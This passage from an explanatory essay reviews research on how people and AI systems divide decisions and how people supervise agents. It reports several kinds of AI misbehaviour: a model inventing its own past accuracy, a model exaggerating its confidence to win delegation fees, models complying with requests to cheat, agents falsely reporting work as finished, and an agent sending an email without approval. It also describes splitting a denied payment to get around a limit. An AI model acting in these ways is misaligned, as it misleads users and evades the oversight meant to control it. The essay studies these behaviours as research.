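The four-decision example is too favourable to asking, though, because an officer can usually read the file. If she sees the debts too, she has both facts, and handing over the case works just as well as asking. The choice then depends on whether she or the system combines the information better. The evidence so far often favours a formula, as it did with Meehl's skilled readers.

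The kind of information the system requests from a person also matters. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the rule that merged the loan officer's recommendation with the model's 18%, using labels that 145 people had given to photographs. The classifier was given the same photographs, so the rule counted the shared evidence twice, and the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combined predictions. In another test, the classifier was given only an image of a skin lesion, while a simulated person knew only the lesion's location and the patient's age and sex. There, the best-calibrated classifier did produce the best combined predictions. A bank would therefore gain more by asking the officer for facts missing from the file than for a second opinion on it.

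Asking the officer for information also has drawbacks. The bank needs past files that include her answers, but it has no recorded answers to a new question. If the model makes the decision after she supplies a fact, a refusal would probably still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, sorted mammograms by an AI risk score, without estimating how good each radiologist was. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to Sweden's standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a commercial system, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored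 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The AI determined how much human attention a scan received but never cleared or recalled a woman on its own, so this was not deferral in the strict sense. The radiologists also saw the risk score. For scores of 8 and above, they could view marks around suspicious areas, but were supposed to switch these on only after reading the scan without them. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

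An interim analysis shows how strongly the scores separated the scans. These are the cancers that radiologists found among the first 39,690 women in the AI group who had a score.

| AI risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

A second reader can help only by finding a cancer or preventing a false alarm. Low-scoring cases include so few cancers that, by the same reasoning as the bank's, the second radiologist's time is more useful elsewhere.

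*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this would save about 970 hours, though nobody measured the actual time.

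The extra cancers must have come from changes such as the marks, the visible scores and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women, because no scan was assigned more readers than it would have had under the standard procedure. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Lång and colleagues let readers see the scores because they expected this to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones.

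Radiologists used their own judgment as well as the scores. In the interim analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women in the highest-risk category, and 136 of the women they recalled (72%) had cancer. If they had recalled all 490, at least 28% would have had cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time, which a trial of under two years may not reveal.

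Detecting more cancers is only useful if screening isn't missing others or finding harmless ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the result doesn't establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

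Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group (*p* = 0.031), while 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both. The percentage of cancers caught is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises with every extra cancer found, including any that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening. Reassuringly, most of the increase was in small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the three MASAI reports measured deaths from breast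 cancer or overdiagnosis.

All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and those with two years' experience or less could not read scans alone. Other centres may also need to adjust the thresholds. The manufacturer had set the system to give about a tenth of scans each score, but only 7.2% received a 10. A clinic where 15% of scans received a 10 would save less work.

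The obvious next step is to let the AI clear the lowest-scoring scans alone. In the interim analysis, radiologists read 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 scans an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. Whether to spend that time depends on what else the radiologists could do with it.

A better AI would help only partly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, found that a newer version of the same system gave 93.5% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. For interval cancers, which screening misses, the share was about 45% with both versions, so more than half would still score 9 or below.

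Women also tell the clinic things that don't show on the scan. Of the 440 women with scores of 1 to 9 whom radiologists recalled in the interim analysis, 114 had reported a symptom, such as a lump. An AI that cleared these scans from the image alone would miss that information, so the clinic would have to ask every woman about symptoms and send those who reported one to a radiologist.

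## How well do people choose what to hand to an AI?

People choose poorly, mainly because they often can't tell which cases they will get wrong. In the best-known experiments, an AI that passed its uncertain cases to people did much better than alone, while people who could pass cases to the same AI barely improved. Dislike of algorithms explains little of the difference.

This matters in cases like the parental leave, where the loan officer knows something that isn't in the file.

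### One hundred photographs

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports two main studies with 902 people recruited online. Each participant classified the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten possible labels for each, and earned five cents per correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that was among the best available when the first study ran in August 2018. It gives each label a score that can be read as the probability that the label is correct. The highest score for each photograph averaged 0.769, and the AI classified 77 of the photographs correctly, so it was well calibrated overall.

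In the first study, some people classified photographs alone, and others could press a button to delegate a photograph to the AI. Those who could delegate knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers. To test delegation from the AI to people, the researchers paired the AI with each member of a third group, who had classified all the photographs themselves. The person's answer replaced the AI's whenever the AI's top score for a photograph was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

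| Who classifies the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that can delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division between the two | 89.9% |

Participants could have gained about 18 points by delegating exactly the photographs they would have got wrong. They gained about 2, a difference that chance could explain, and would have scored higher by delegating everything. When the AI delegated, it gained 10 of a possible 13 points. It did not need a skilled partner, since only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. The AI kept the answers with the highest confidence scores, so even a fairly weak partner could spoil only the more doubtful ones.

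The study simulated the pairings after people had classified the photographs. They had seen easy and hard photographs mixed together and did not know that an AI would use some of their answers. Someone who received only the hard ones might get tired or try harder.

The result held when the researchers repeated the task in 2021 with low-resolution copies of the images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, while people working alone scored 48%. With a threshold of 0.5, the AI would have scored about 63% by delegating some images to people. That threshold was the best one in hindsight, but almost any other would also have beaten both the AI and the people alone.

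### Too seldom, or the wrong cases

A person can delegate too few cases or delegate the wrong ones. *Enhancing AI Use*, a later paper on the same problem, calls the first a problem of delegation frequency and the second a problem of delegation effectiveness. Being more willing to use an AI can correct the frequency, but it doesn't help people pick the right cases.

Fügener and colleagues designed their second study to tell the two apart. Its 453 participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked. A second was advised to delegate every photograph rated below 4, and for a third the computer delegated those photographs automatically.

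Without advice, people delegated 13% of the photographs and scored 74.8%. With the advice, they delegated 34% and scored 76.7%. Automatic delegation handed over about the same share and scored 77.5%. That was less than 3 points better than people did without advice, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not detectably better than the AI alone. The best possible division of the same photographs would have scored about 12 points higher still.

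The researchers attribute the rest mainly to weak metaknowledge. On the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people could classify alone, participants were less certain about the harder ones and delegated them more often. On the other 41, neither their certainty nor their delegation had any detectable relation to difficulty. Participants sensibly delegated the photographs they felt unsure about, but their certainty was a poor guide to difficulty.

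People's certainty was still some guide to their accuracy. When people in the free-choice group kept a photograph, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. The rule may have been part of the problem, because it compared people's certainty with the AI's average accuracy of 77%, not with its accuracy on the photographs they found hard. If people under the automatic rule were also right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 60% of those it received. It would then have been better to leave people some of the photographs they rated 3. To delegate well, people need to know the AI's weaknesses as well as their own.

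### Aversion and appreciation

Studies of people's willingness to rely on algorithms have found both aversion and appreciation. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who watched an algorithm make mistakes lost more confidence in it than in a human who made mistakes at the same task, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to another person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. Fügener and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied reactions to errors and did not find a general distrust of algorithms.

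Fügener's participants seemed fairly willing to delegate. Their delegation rate more than doubled after they were given a rule, which is hard to explain if they disliked the AI. The one sign of reluctance came from the group whose low certainty ratings triggered delegation automatically. They reported higher certainty than the other groups did, perhaps to avoid handing over photographs.

Showing people the AI's mistakes also made little difference. In a further experiment with 289 people, half saw the AI's answer and the right answer after each photograph. They delegated 12.4% of photographs, compared with 12.0% for the others, and their accuracy was almost the same. But both groups scored below 55%, far worse than participants in 2018. The researchers link this to a general decline in the quality of online participants' work during the pandemic. Participants may have given little attention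 to both the photographs and the feedback.

### Knowing the case and knowing the AI

If people don't know their own weak spots or the AI's, telling them about both should help. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 240 people to judge from an American's age, education, occupation and working hours whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw twelve such people and chose, for each one, whether to delegate the judgment to an AI. One group could see how income varied with each attribute, such as the share of high earners in an occupation. Another could see how accurate the AI was for people with a given attribute. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

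Information about incomes alone raised the joint accuracy of person and AI by 1.7 percentage points over the control group, and information about the AI alone raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Both kinds of information together raised it by 7.2 points. The AI was better at the task than the people were, but people given both kinds of information did not delegate significantly more cases than the control group, so their gain didn't come from simply leaving more to the AI.

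Better delegation may only partly explain the higher scores. Someone who has seen how income varies with occupation can also guess incomes more accurately, which raises her score on the cases she keeps. Participants who had information about the AI also reported a higher mental load, so a loan officer with ninety seconds for each file might not look at it.

Explanations can change metaknowledge as well. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this in two experiments where people made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Participants who first saw explanations of the AI's logic became better at matching their confidence to their performance, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit depended on what the explanation revealed about the AI's logic. People may therefore learn about their own judgment from explanations, a benefit that accuracy scores in assisted decisions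 would not measure.

People also judge an AI's accuracy from experience, and they carry that judgment from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with what appeared to be one AI on three tasks of ten cases each. The researchers scripted it to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. After each case, participants saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next one.

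Participants moved their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have, given how firmly they held their starting views. Suppose someone believes the AI is 60% accurate, as firmly as if she had already watched it get six of ten cases right. After seeing one mistake, she should lower her estimate to about 55% (6 ÷ 11). A participant like her would have lowered it only to about 57%.

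When participants started a new task, their estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 3 points higher for every 10 points higher it had been at the end of the previous task. They delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in themselves. A loan officer who has seen an AI write excellent letters may therefore expect too much of its estimates of loan default risk.

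Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That is too strict, since performance on one task is often some evidence of a system's general quality, and participants could not have known that the accuracy levels were scripted. The slow updating is a clearer failing. It is also a problem for a bank, where outcomes take years to arrive and an officer might see only a few of the model's mistakes before a new version replaces it.

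### An AI that gains from being chosen

The obvious remedy is for the AI to state its confidence before the person decides whether to delegate. GoogLeNet's scores were good enough for this, but they are a by-product of choosing among fixed labels, so they don't show that a language model can describe its own abilities accurately. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested models in a game where they could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 tracked its teammate's accuracy fairly well, but it sometimes invented a figure for its own past accuracy, apparently to fit the decision it was about to make. xAI's Grok 3 was biased towards delegating. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but it isn't safe to assume that they would match the classifier's 10-point gain.

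A model may misstate its chance of success even when it can estimate that chance accurately. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user can do a task herself at a cost of *e* and be sure of success, or pay the agent a smaller fee *c*. If success is worth *r* to her, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. For example, suppose a finished credit report is worth €100 to the officer, writing it takes €40 of her time and the agent charges €10. She should delegate when the agent's chance is above 70%.

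The agent knows whether its chance of succeeding at this task is high, say 90%, or low, say 40%, and reports one or the other. Some agents are always honest, and others report whatever earns them the most over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has, or how often its tasks are within its abilities.

Honest reporting by everyone can't last in this game. If the officer believed every report, she would blame bad luck whenever an agent that claimed a 90% chance failed, because honest agents that claim 90% also fail one time in ten. An agent with a 40% chance could then claim 90%, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. When she is more suspicious, an agent that cares about the next fee bluffs only some of the time. It may even understate its chances, since she learns nothing about an agent she turns down. In the model, this can happen only if she thinks honest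 agents are a minority.

The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so any false report was due to the incentives, not a lack of self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of reputation and weight on the immediate fee, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. If the two kinds of task were equally common, more than a third of its confident reports would be false.

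On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the same incentives made an overconfident model more overconfident. Asked directly, it stated an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points when it was asked directly to 19 in the game. When it reported confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

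Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports in the simplified game at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Scepticism would recover less than a third of this loss, because when the agent reports "90%" for good and bad prospects alike, she can't tell them apart even if she knows it exaggerates.

In these simulations, a formula stood in for the user, and the researchers supplied the incentive to exaggerate. They suggest that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive, but they did not test this on a deployed product. A bank could also detect the exaggeration by logging each report with its outcome. If an agent reported 90% confidence on each of a hundred tasks but completed only 74, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank could then stop relying on the reports, but it couldn't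 recover the information lost through exaggeration.

### What people want to keep

People may have reasons other than accuracy to keep a task for themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks an AI agent might do for them, spread across nine areas of life. Each respondent judged one task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

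People wanted to delegate most in travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and least in mental health and emotional support (1.51). In mental health, 32% of answers were "none", twice the share across all areas. Only 15% of all answers were "the entire amount". People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less when they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries differed a lot between areas but did not predict how much people wanted to delegate once the analysis controlled for the other factors.

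Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and a person makes the important decisions. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers give this conclusion mixed support. About two-thirds asked for help or collaboration and nearly half asked the AI to do the task itself, but only 9% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Some people may take that right for granted, but others may not have thought about it, which would be a worse sign for how well they would supervise an agent at work.

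All respondents had used AI before, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so the general public may want to keep more tasks for themselves. Respondents were also judging imaginary agents. If someone says she would delegate half of her travel planning, we still don't know which half, and Fügener's results suggest that she might choose badly. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that as agents take on longer tasks, users have fewer chances to step in and more depends on their first instructions, so the choice of what to delegate matters more.

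### Goals instead of rules

People may also delegate a task because they would rather not do part of it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a standard measure of cheating. Participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and, for each roll, received the reported number in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

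| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a study of 597 people, where the researchers assigned the method, and in one of 801, where participants in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. Turning a dial towards profit has the same effect as writing the rule "if it's a 2, report a 6", but the person doesn't have to spell out the lie. Chan's participants protected themselves in a similar way by avoiding explanations that might have revealed discrimination.

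The 15% doesn't show how many managers are honest, because the experiment offered no honest way to raise profit. A die roll pays more only if someone misreports it, so asking for more profit meant asking for cheating. A bank's lending agent can raise profits in many honest ways, and a manager who tells it to do so may mean only those. The stakes were also only a few cents. There is little sign that people sought out a machine to cheat for them, because about half of those with a choice delegated, whichever method they were offered.

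Köbis and colleagues then let people write instructions in ordinary language, to a human agent or to a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. Across the two experiments, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, although refusing cost them money. Replacing a human agent with one of these models therefore led to more cheating even when people asked for no more of it, because human agents had refused most requests to cheat fully.

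All four models are several generations old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The safeguard results may stay useful for longer. A specific prohibition, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", worked better than general reminders about fairness and integrity, and it worked best when the researchers attached it to the user's own instructions. But writing such a prohibition requires foreseeing each kind of misconduct, and people give an agent a goal partly so that they don't have to foresee everything it might do.

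## Can people supervise an AI agent that does a whole task?

People can supervise an agent, but approving its actions one at a time works badly. Users approve nearly every request, and in one large test most of them let a plainly dangerous command through. An automated check did far better in the same test, though the company that ran the test sells the agent. Users question plans more often than individual actions, and they do interrupt agents that go off course. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who adopted agents earlier than other professions.

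### One invoice, from inbox to payment

Suppose the bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a cleaning company sends an invoice for €4,800. The agent reads it, finds the purchase order, compares the two, looks up the supplier's account number, makes the payment, files the invoice and tells the accounts clerk that it has matched and paid the invoice. But the agent overlooked a €600 credit note, which the company had sent because its cleaners missed a week.

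A decision aid with the same flaw would have shown the clerk the wrong amount before any money moved, whereas the agent has already paid. A regular supplier will probably return the €600, but a fraudster who had put a false account number on the invoice would not. Errors also accumulate over linked steps. If the agent gets each of the seven steps right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it handles only 87% of invoices without a mistake. The clerk may not notice the mistakes, because she is reading a summary from the same agent that missed the credit note.

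Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set controls before a task, planned it with the agent, monitored the work and reviewed the result. The clerk can oversee an agent in much the same ways.

| When | What the clerk could do | What can still go wrong |
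|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Set limits, such as no payments over €5,000 and none to unregistered accounts | A mistake within the limits, such as the €600 |
| At the plan | Read the proposed steps and add a search for credit notes | The agent does a listed step badly |
| Before a step | Approve the payment or refuse it | The request doesn't show the credit note |
| During the work | Interrupt when the agent opens the wrong purchase order | She is busy with something else |
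| Afterwards | Compare a sample of payments with the original documents | The money has already gone |

A person reviewing an agent's action can also do more than approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system that separates confirming an action from changing its details before the agent continues. A clerk with the second option could correct an amount from €4,800 to €4,200. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied a €6,000 payment might try two payments of €3,000.

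### Who plans, who executes and who interrupts

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per user message on average.

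Users who knew the subject well handed over longer stretches of work, about 12 actions per message compared with 5 for novices. By the strictest measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or greater expertise. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert at reconciling accounts. However, a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert when a session goes well.

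An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

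That is plausible, but part of the increase may be automatic, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing and has little need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so some supervision depended on the agent detecting when it was uncertain.

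*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that careful checking of an agent's output doesn't carry over to its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. The clerk could likewise check every invoice total but approve a request to open the payroll folder without looking closely, and the payment would not show that the folder had been opened.

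Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20% logged or audited agents' actions, although 41% often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

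### Checking the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch, so the researchers could compare what people checked with what was wrong. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the error in only 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

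In one task, similar to the invoice, the code had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Participants made at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of the 43 failures happened despite checking. In 34 failures, their checks produced no evidence of the error. In another five, the evidence was on the screen but they didn't see what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the error but failed to fix it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. An accounts clerk who has dealt with credit notes is probably a better supervisor than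 a colleague whose only relevant experience is with agents.

An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the second figure suggestive because it comes from only six people.

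### Good work that nobody approved

Supervision can also fail when the work is good. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports a study of 20 computer science undergraduates who did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

Participants were bothered by one task, emailing a professor. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 on this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the others, and their trust was lowest, at 3.10. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent did more than the user would have authorised, even if it did so competently.

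High stakes alone didn't make students want to approve the agent's actions. That wish was lowest, at 2.40, when the agent identified which version of an assignment to submit, because students could still check the file before submitting it. The researchers suggest that people object when an action can't be undone and other people see it, but acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways to establish this. The email also had the lowest rating for success, 3.70, so its quality may explain some of the unease.

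The task was to draft and send an email, and one student had told the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused first. "Unauthorised" is not quite the right word here either, because the student had authorised the email, but without seeing it. A clerk who tells an agent to pay an invoice may similarly expect to see the amount and the account number before the payment is made. A sample of twenty students from one university can't show how common this feeling is, but all of them agreed about the missing preview, which is hard to dismiss.

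Satisfaction ratings collected at the end of a task could easily miss this problem. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (October 2026) proposed recording delegation step by step from ordinary software events. Each record would cover what the person handed over, what she checked afterwards, and whether she took back control. For the invoice, it might show that the clerk delegated everything up to the payment, opened the invoice but not the credit note, and recovered €600 three days later. Another clerk who delegated less but checked nothing might have supervised worse.

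Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built the system. Their experiment, with 56 people at an Italian technical university, measured only what participants said they would do on a similar future task. In 79% of the cases where participants reported high trust in the AI, they said they would still verify its work or do without it. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a record of behaviour. But logs can also be misleading. In the programming experiment, people who fixed the hidden errors spent more of their time not typing, so a simple log might have marked the best reviewers as inactive.

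### Does supervising weaken the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and interrupt users with requests for approval. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge warned. If developers treat quick approvals as signs of success and train on them, the next agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved even faster.

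The evidence for these steps is uneven. Approval fatigue has good support, but lasting skill loss does not yet, because the two colonoscopy studies disagreed. The training loop is a reasonable hypothesis, since developers train models on human feedback and people tend to prefer agreeable answers, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Participants in the programming experiment improved after seeing how their first solutions had done. They fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second. A single session is weak evidence about years of use, but the result suggests that supervising need not make people worse if they find out what they missed.

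Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** have the clerk write down the amount she expects before she sees the agent's.
- **Decision design:** limit what the agent may do alone, and present related actions together for review.
- **Monitoring of reviewers:** plant errors, and watch for reviews that get faster while approvals stay the same.
- **Training:** have people regularly do the task without AI.
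- **Workload:** require breaks and rotate staff.
- **Roles:** choose reviewers who know the work, don't gain from approving it and aren't paid for speed.

Many of these measures come from research on older kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on agents. Some also have drawbacks. Friction uses up the time the agent was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn the monitoring of reviewers into surveillance.

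They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. They agree with the second objection, that better tools would help, but say that no interface eliminates a reviewer's exhaustion. They reject the third, that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because alignment training itself relies on human judgments. This last reply is a strong argument against removing people altogether, but a weaker one against having them review fewer decisions, which their own proposals for decision design would also do.

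### Fewer approvals, or automatic ones

Anthropic went further in August 2026 and made an automated check the default in Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. The check is a classifier that blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of individual requests but rejecting 39% of the agent's plans. These figures fit the idea that people think harder about plans than about individual requests, but they don't prove it. The high approval rate may be justified, as with the police officers who used VioGén, and users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another.

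A controlled test gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

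The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so routine approval by these testers would have added almost nothing. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a clerk handling the bank's money. The test also didn't measure how many harmless actions the classifier blocks. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

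*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of supervising an AI agent, using 113 participants who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

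| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| Model filters requests | 10 | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

Seeing fewer requests did not make people more careful. People who saw ten requests approved 46% of the excess actions, and those who saw all 18 approved 40%. This suggests that cutting the number of requests isn't enough. It doesn't refute the case for fewer approvals, because 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

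The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that the assistant asked about. Choosing "ask" was understandable, because the four broad categories left no way to allow spending on a requested airport ride but forbid the lounge pass. Yan also recruited some participants for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully random.

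The bank can write narrower rules, because it knows what a normal payment looks like. It could let the agent prepare payments but not release any to a new account, and have ordinary software search for credit notes before each payment. If the clerk has ten hours for 1,000 invoices and must approve all seven steps of each, she has about five seconds per request. As with the loan files, reviewing fewer cases would give her more time for each. If she has to review only the 60 payments with a new account or an unusual amount, she has ten minutes for each, enough to telephone the supplier on a number she already has. She would still need to check a random sample of the other 940 against the original documents, to look for mistakes that the rules don't cover.

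## Who holds authority and responsibility when an organisation decides with AI?

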